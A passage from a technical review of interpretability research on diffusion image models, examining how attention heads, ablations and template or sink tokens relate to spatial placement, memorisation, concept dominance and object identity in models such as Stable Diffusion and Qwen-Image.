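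In PixArt-Sigma, the researchers blocked one word at a time in the prompt with the highest accuracy, "A dog is on the left of a human". Most of the spatial information came from the relation word, with some from the nouns. This mixes the two patterns in the small models, but it comes from a single prompt. The search through the weights found three prominent heads. The researchers report no ablation of these heads, so whether PixArt-Sigma needs them to place objects remains untested.

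An ablation is also hard to interpret when the model rarely places objects correctly. If relation accuracy is already close to chance, removing a head can't lower it much, even if the model's few successes depend entirely on that head.

### A pair of heads and a hidden second stage

*A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2026) goes further with ablation than the earlier study, which Wang also co-wrote and which used a similar task. Li and Wang tested a model with 6 layers, 36 cross-attention heads and a T5 text encoder on about 1,000 synthetic prompts.

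Setting the output of L0H0 to zero lowered spatial accuracy from 0.84 to 0.35. Removing L1H2 as well brought the total loss to 64 percentage points. The interaction between the two heads, meaning the loss beyond the sum of their separate effects, was 8.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 15.7). By these figures, removing L1H2 alone would lower accuracy by only about 7 points, compared with about 16 when L0H0 has already been removed. Li and Wang used four methods to search for more interacting heads, but no other head they tested had an interaction larger than 1.3 points in either direction.

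The second stage, which gives the objects their shapes and colours, is spread over the heads of Layer 2. Removing Layer 2 alone had almost no effect, but removing it together with Layer 0 damaged colour and shape far more than expected from the separate removals. Testing Layer 2 by itself, or removing both layers but measuring only spatial accuracy, would have missed its role. This is a real case of the problem shown by the invented pair of outline heads.

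A head's attention map can show the right pattern before the model can place objects well. During training, the heads' directional pattern strengthened rapidly between epochs 750 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but accuracy lagged by about 200 epochs.

The two studies' findings about T5 seem to conflict. According to Li and Wang, L0H0 and L1H2 turn the relation word into a directional pattern on the 8 × 8 grid. Wang and colleagues found that blocking the relation word hardly mattered, because the model relied on the second shape word.

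Both could be right. T5 may put similar information about direction into several words, and a head that responds to it in the relation word may also respond to it in the shape word. Probing the head with the relation word would then produce a clean slope even if the model didn't need that word. Setting a head's output to zero can't show which word the model needs, because it removes what the head takes from all words at once. A better test would block only the relation word in L0H0 and L1H2, then only the second shape word, and compare the losses.

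The models may also differ. The smaller model has no L3H7, because it has only six heads per layer, numbered 0 to 5. Separate training runs could also have led to different solutions.

### Memorised images in U-Nets

Evidence about larger pretrained models comes mainly from U-Nets, and two studies of them reach opposite conclusions about how far a few heads can account for a failure. The more positive study, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026), examines memorisation in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, where a model reproduces a training image almost exactly.

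They compared each cross-attention head's map in the pass with the prompt, A_c, with its map in the pass without it, A_u:

score = 1 − cos(A_c, A_u)

A score of 0 means the prompt doesn't change the shape of the map. For memorised images, a few heads in the first four layers scored much higher than the rest, while the scores for other images were more even.

To find out whether these heads cause the copying, Lian and colleagues weakened three heads at a time in each of the first four layers. These were the three with the highest scores, the three with the lowest, or three chosen at random. They measured copying with SSCD, which scores how similar a generated image is to the training image. Weakening the top three reduced copying substantially, while weakening the bottom three had almost no effect. Weakening random heads reduced it moderately, which makes sense because three random heads out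 of eight include about one of the top three on average.

They also developed a gentler method that removes only what the prompt adds to a head's output. The table shows the result of applying it to the top three heads per layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Lower similarity means less copying, and a higher CLIP score means a better match with the prompt.

| Layers treated | Similarity to the training image | CLIP score |
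| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 |
| 0 to 3 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.269 |
| 8 to 11 | 0.441 | 0.293 |
| 12 to 15 | 0.396 | 0.297 |
| 4 to 15 | 0.218 | 0.193 |

Treating 12 heads in the first four layers reduced copying more than treating 36 heads in the other twelve layers, and did less damage to the match between image and prompt. On 500 ordinary prompts, the same treatment barely changed the CLIP score, from 0.3386 to 0.3390, so it doesn't weaken prompts in general.

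NeMo, an earlier method for finding single neurons responsible for memorisation, gives independent support for the heads that Lian and colleagues selected. Of the neurons it found, 61 per cent were in those heads. If Lian and colleagues selected three heads out of eight, as in their main test, chance would give about 38 per cent.

The result shows that a few heads are responsible for much of the copying in a given image, and that their sensitivity to the prompt helps to find them. However, the program selects the heads again for each prompt, so the result doesn't identify a fixed set of memorisation heads for all images.

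There is little evidence yet that this holds for DiTs. In Stable Diffusion 3, only 32 of the 500 test prompts still produced images similar enough to count. The treatment lowered these images' average similarity from 0.337 to 0.222, but adding random words to the prompt lowered it almost as much, to 0.225. Lian and colleagues present this as a check that the method works on a DiT, not as an account of how DiTs memorise.

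### One concept crowding out another in U-Nets

Given the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", Stable Diffusion usually draws the castle and leaves out the coaster. Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, collected 300 prompts with this problem and searched two U-Nets, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, for the heads responsible.

To measure dominance, they asked a vision-language model five yes-or-no questions about each concept. If C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of "yes" answers for the dominant and the missing concept, the score is

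100 × C₁(5 − C₂) / 25

An image with five "yes" answers for the castle and one for the coaster scores 100 × 5 × 4 / 25 = 80. The researchers count a score of 36 or more as dominance.

They then disabled the cross-attention heads one at a time and checked whether any single ablation solved the problem. For comparison, they did the same with 500 prompts that lead to memorised images.

| Problem | Model | Prompts that at least one single-head ablation fixed |
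| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 388 of 500 (77.6%) |
| Dominance | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 136 of 300 (45.3%) |
| Dominance | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 36 of 300 (12.0%) |

Jeong and Lee conclude that memorisation depends on a few heads and dominance on many. Removing two or three heads from the same layer supports this, as it fixed more of the memorised images. In the dominance cases, it mostly spoiled the picture in Stable Diffusion 1.4 without restoring the missing object, and it left most pictures unchanged in version 2.1.

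Even the 45.3 per cent figure may overstate what single heads do. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 heads to try, so each prompt had 128 chances of success. A prompt could also enter the collection if three of its ten test images showed no dominance. An ablation could therefore count as a success merely by changing the picture, much as a new random seed would. The researchers could have corrected for this by disturbing the model in 128 random ways of similar size and counting how often that worked.

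The search could still have missed a small group of heads that matters. A layer with eight heads has 28 possible pairs and 56 possible groups of three, and the search covered ten of each, chosen at random. Lian and colleagues reduced copying most when they chose the three heads by their scores. The search also never combined heads from different layers, so it would have missed a pair like L0H0 and L1H2.

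The type of ablation matters too. Jeong and Lee multiplied a head's scores by 0.00001 before the softmax, which makes them nearly equal. The head then gives every text token about the same weight and still adds the average of their values to the image. The test therefore removes the differences in weight between tokens but not the head's whole output, much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test.

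Dominance also occurs in PixArt, a DiT, where 67 per cent of the same prompts exceeded the threshold. But the head ablations cover only the two U-Nets, so we can't infer from them whether a DiT would show the same spread across heads.

The attention maps also did not show which layers were most effective to ablate. In layers 8 to 10 of Stable Diffusion 1.4, counting from one, the dominant concept received the most attention at the first step for 253 of the 300 prompts. But the single-head ablations that helped were mostly in layers 1 to 6. Strengthening attention to the missing concept and weakening attention to the dominant one in the early steps lowered the average dominance score only from 80.1 to 74.8.

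## When do a head's map and its causal role disagree?

In Qwen-Image, removing heads that attend strongly to the prompt can have little effect, while heads that barely attend to it can determine whether the picture shows an apple or a banana. Li and colleagues report this in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, where they transplant, mask and remove parts of the model's attention. Qwen-Image uses joint attention and has 60 blocks of 24 heads, or 1,440 heads.

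### Five tokens with no content of their own

Qwen-Image's text encoder is a chat model, so the software wraps each prompt in a chat template before encoding it. The DiT receives the prompt's tokens followed by five template tokens that are the same for every prompt: a marker that closes the user's message, a line break, a marker that opens the assistant's reply, the word "assistant" and another line break.

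On GenEval's short prompts, which average 7.9 tokens, the five template tokens received 76 per cent of the attention that image tokens gave to text. If every text token had received equal attention, their share would have been 39 per cent (5/12.9). On DPG-Bench's longer prompts, which average 82 tokens, their share fell to 29 per cent, but each template token still received about seven times as much attention as the average prompt token.

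In the encoder, the template tokens can attend to the prompt, so they might contain a summary of it. To test this, Li and colleagues averaged the encoded template over 100 prompts and used that average in place of the encoded template for 40 other prompts. The median similarity to the original images was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. In a few cases the object changed completely, sometimes into a portrait of a person, which is also what the model draws for an empty prompt. Stronger guidance mostly prevented this. The template tokens therefore contain very little about the prompt when they enter the DiT.

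### Turning an apple into a banana

Li and colleagues ran the model with the prompt "An apple" and again with "A banana". They then repeated the apple run, copying the queries, keys and values of more and more heads from the banana run. Copying all three gives a head the output it had in the banana run, so this is patching applied to many heads at once. They fixed the random seed, so the image tokens in both runs start from the same noise and can diverge only through attention. Swapping all 1,440 heads must therefore produce the banana, and the experiment measures how soon the banana appears when the heads are swapped in different orders.

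The researchers ranked the heads by the average attention weight from image tokens to the prompt's own tokens, excluding the template. When they started with the heads that attend most to the prompt, the banana didn't appear and the picture became more like the portrait, but when they started with those that attend least, the apple became a banana after about 18 per cent of the heads (roughly 260).

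The first 270 heads in that second order are unevenly spread over the network. Li and colleagues also swapped each group on its own.

| Blocks | Heads among the 270 | Effect of swapping only these heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | 89 | The fruit changes cleanly |
| 11 to 50 | 96 | Almost no change |
| 51 to 60 | 85 | The fruit changes, with some distortion |

89 heads, about 6 per cent of the total, are enough to change the fruit. Li and colleagues conclude that early blocks determine the object's identity, middle blocks carry it forward and late blocks refine it.

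If a head puts little weight on the prompt, we can't tell from that weight whether it attends to the template or to other parts of the image. The transplant also copied what image tokens receive from one another, which in the banana run may already include parts of a banana.

To separate these routes, the researchers swapped the queries, keys and values of one group of tokens at a time. Swaps on the prompt tokens barely changed the apple until they covered nearly every block, while swaps on the template tokens disrupted the picture early. Neither produced a banana, even when the swap covered all 60 blocks.

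Li and colleagues infer that part of the object's identity is in the prompt tokens and especially the image tokens. The template tokens can therefore disrupt the apple but cannot specify a banana. Calling them "semantic registers" is reasonable if it means they help to maintain the object, but not if it means they store it by themselves.

### From the prompt to the image and back into the text

The researchers also traced how information about the object reaches the template tokens. When they stopped these tokens from attending to the prompt, starting with the first block and then adding more, the apple stayed largely intact. They then stopped the template tokens from attending to the image instead. Masking only the first block had little effect, but masking the first two made the apple disappear.

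Li and colleagues explain this as a route with three stages:

1. In the first block, the image tokens take the object's identity from the prompt.
2. In the second block, the template tokens take it from the image tokens.
3. In later blocks, the image tokens repeatedly take it back from the template tokens.

However, the mask may do more than remove information. When a template token can't attend to the image, it has to divide all its attention among the seven text tokens. This could give it an unusual vector, which image tokens then attend to strongly in later blocks. The apple might disappear because that vector is abnormal, not because it lacks information about apples. Substituting average keys and values, as Kim and colleagues did, would be a cleaner test.

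*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (Ge, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for a route from image to text and back. The paper studies how FLUX.2 edits a reference image. When the researchers decoded the text tokens from the middle of an edit into a new picture, the reference's colour appeared in every colour test and its style in 92 per cent of the style tests, but a person's exact identity never appeared. Copying these text tokens into an edit of a different reference image also transferred colour and style, but not identity.

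Ge and colleagues traced the effect to padding tokens, which also have no content of their own. Their experiments change whole groups of tokens, so the results support this route but don't show which heads are involved. The experiments also tested information from a reference image, which may travel differently from information in a prompt.

### Heads that hold the picture together

Some heads in Qwen-Image place nearly all their attention on other image tokens. Li and colleagues call them rendering heads, because silencing even a small fraction of them turned the picture into a mosaic of unrelated patches. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, and they acknowledge that some heads also have other roles.

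A rendering head would look almost empty in a grid of word maps. If an image position gives only 0.01 of its attention to all the text, no single word can receive more than that. Someone choosing heads by their "cat" maps would therefore miss the heads whose removal does the most visible damage.

### Removing 288 heads

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison between attention and importance by removing 288 heads, a fifth of the model's total, chosen in three different ways. They measured accuracy on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the requested numbers, colours and positions. They also used HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people prefer.

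| Heads removed | GenEval | HPSv3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| 288 with the most attention to the prompt | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| 288 with the most attention to the template | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| 288 chosen at random | 51.3 | 4.86 |

The researchers removed the same number of heads in each case, so the differences come from which heads they removed. Prompt attention is a poor guide to importance here, since removing the heads with the most of it does much less harm than removing random ones.

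The same comparison also complicates the account of the template tokens. Removing the heads that attend most to these tokens did more damage than removing the prompt readers, but far less than removing random heads. A random fifth of the heads would include about a fifth of the rendering heads, which may explain why removing random heads caused a collapse.

Li, Yang and colleagues found the reverse on Z-Image, where removing the 50 strongest sink heads did slightly more damage than removing 50 random ones. Their definition of a sink head is broader, because the most attended token can be anywhere in the text or image. They also removed far fewer heads, which may have left enough rendering heads to keep the picture coherent.

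Li, Yang and colleagues then compared three ways of changing the 50 strongest sink heads. The table gives the average change in four quality scores.

| Change to the 50 heads | FLUX.1 | Z-Image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the attention scores of the sink tokens | −0.19% | −0.36% |
| Set the sink tokens' values to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% |
| Remove the heads | −4.19% | −2.36% |

Most of the drop in scores appears only when the whole head is removed, so the tokens that dominate these heads' maps account for only a small part of what the heads contribute.

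### Are the prompt readers "causally inert"?

Li and colleagues call the heads that attend most to the prompt "causally inert", which would mean that changing them has no effect. The abstract posted in July 2026 uses the weaker word "dispensable", which fits the evidence better.

Removing prompt-reading heads changes the pictures. With 360 heads removed, GenEval fell only from 76.1 to 74.7, but HPSv3 fell from 9.56 to 8.76. The perceptual distance from the original pictures was 0.39, whereas removing heads that had no effect would have left it at zero. The changes were smaller with 216 heads removed, with GenEval at 75.8, HPSv3 at 9.47 and the distance at 0.21.

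Li and colleagues also left the first 20 per cent of denoising steps unpruned, because the early steps are more sensitive and determine the object's identity. The latent could therefore already contain the right objects in the right places before the heads were removed. The result shows that the model can finish most pictures without these heads, but it does not show whether the model needs them in the early steps. Removing the same heads only during those steps would test this.

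The transplant does cover the start of generation, but it doesn't support calling the heads inert either. Swapping the prompt readers first pushed the picture away from the apple and towards a portrait, which wouldn't have happened if those heads had no effect. The proposed route also requires image tokens to take the object's identity from the prompt in the first block, so at least some heads must read the prompt and affect the picture.

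Li and colleagues tested the transplant in a distilled version of Qwen-Image, trained to generate in two steps, and ran the model for only one. Distillation barely changed the attention pattern, and the template still took 77 per cent of text attention on GenEval. But we don't know whether 18 per cent of heads would also be enough in the full model, where later steps could undo or strengthen the change.

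Some evidence from another model suggests that early attention to text matters. In *TSGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained DiTs on captions with fixed section headings, and the heading markers became sinks. When a prompt lacked the headings, image tokens attended less to text in the early steps and the pictures got worse. Adding a learned gate that suppresses sinks raised the score on ordinary DPG-Bench prompts from 55.5 to 59.0. A gate that also depends on the denoising step raised it to 60.7 and strengthened early attention to text.

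This supports caution about pruning early, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The missing headings would have received some of the text attention, and the model with the better gate also has more parameters (1.25 billion, against 1.16 billion for the model with the simpler gate).

### Repeating the work on two other models

Li and colleagues repeated the attention measurements and the head transplant on FLUX.2 (32 billion parameters) and Krea-2-Turbo (12 billion).

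| Model | Template tokens | Template's share of text attention | Share if all text tokens were equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Image | 5 | 76% | 39% |
| FLUX.2 | 33 | 92% | 80% |
| Krea-2-Turbo | 5 | 67% | 39% |

FLUX.2's 92 per cent is less striking given that its template is about four times as long as the average GenEval prompt. Its sinks are spread over the words of a system message, and "that" is the most attended token more often than any other. In Krea-2-Turbo, the main sink is the final line break.

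They report that the transplants on both models agree with the result on Qwen-Image, so the apple and banana result is less likely to be a quirk of one model. The masking and pruning results cover only the Qwen-Image family, so we can't assume that the full route, or the ranking of heads by importance, is the same in the other two models.

### Suppressing sinks in Stable Diffusion

Wu and Summa found that Stable Diffusion 3 didn't lose the object when they stopped it from attending to its sinks. At every step, they subtracted 10,000 from the score of each head's most attended token before the softmax, which reduced that token's weight to practically zero. If template tokens help to maintain the object, we might have expected the model to lose it.

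Suppressing sinks in layers 6, 12 and 18 together, rather than only in layer 12, raised the CLIP score by 0.0009, which is within the 0.002 that the researchers treated as no practical difference. Suppressing them only in the early, middle or late steps didn't noticeably lower the score either. The researchers also tested self-attention and cross-attention separately in the middle block of Stable Diffusion XL, using 100 prompts, and found no measurable change.

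Masking sinks did change the generated images, mostly because of the text sinks. Masking only the text sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 gave a perceptual distance of 0.160, the same as masking all sinks, while masking only the image sinks gave 0.037.

Stronger suppression also lowered HPS-v2, a preference score. Wu and Summa masked increasing numbers of sinks in layer 12 on 64 prompts and compared the results with masking the same number of random tokens. With one token masked, HPS-v2 didn't clearly differ between sinks and random tokens. Masking 10 sinks lowered it by 0.005 more than masking 10 random tokens, and masking 50 lowered it by 0.020 more. The CLIP score didn't change measurably even at 50.

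These results are compatible with those on Qwen-Image. Wu and Summa blocked sinks in at most 3 of Stable Diffusion 3's 24 layers, so image tokens could still take the same information from them in the other layers. Li and colleagues' mask altered the template tokens themselves in the first two blocks, which affected every later block that used them. The sinks may also play different roles in the two models. Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat template, and Wu and Summa do not establish which text tokens are its sinks.

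They also acknowledge that their scores could miss subtle errors in composition. Their experiments are good evidence that a DiT can match its prompt without its most attended tokens in a few layers, but don't show that it could do so if those tokens were missing everywhere.

### A clear map and an empty one

In Qwen-Image, a head that puts a lot of weight on the prompt is probably safe to remove once the first steps are over. But a head's map can show an object clearly even when the head puts little weight on the word for it. Suppose a cat covers a fifth of the image, and a head gives the word "cat" a weight of 0.02 inside the cat and 0.0005 elsewhere. Drawn on its own colour scale, the map would show a sharp cat, even though the average weight on the word is only 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0044.

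The median total weight on all prompt tokens was 0.027 on GenEval. If this head gave little weight to the other words in the prompt, it would rank low for prompt attention and might be among the heads whose transplant changed the fruit. Li and colleagues ranked heads by total weight, not by how well their maps trace an object, so their ranking doesn't show whether heads with clear maps matter more or less than others.

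An empty "cat" map in a joint-attention model can have several causes:

- The head may attend to template or padding tokens, which can contain information about the cat by the middle of the network. Drawing the maps for those tokens would reveal this.
- It may attend to other image tokens and help to hold the picture together. Its image-to-image map would show where it attends, and removing it would show whether the picture depends on it.
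- It may do very little, as Wen and colleagues found for Mochi's sink heads.

There are fewer possibilities for Wan's head 7, because Wan's text tokens never attend to the video and so can't take the cat's identity from it and pass it back. The prompt reaches the video only through cross-attention, so the 360 cross-attention heads can't all be dispensable, although any one of them might be. Heads that keep the picture coherent are more likely to be among the 360 self-attention heads, which Cole and Grierson's grid leaves out.

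If the "cat" panel in that grid is empty, the head's weight must be on other words, the end token or the padding, so the empty panel also can't mean that the head ignores the text.
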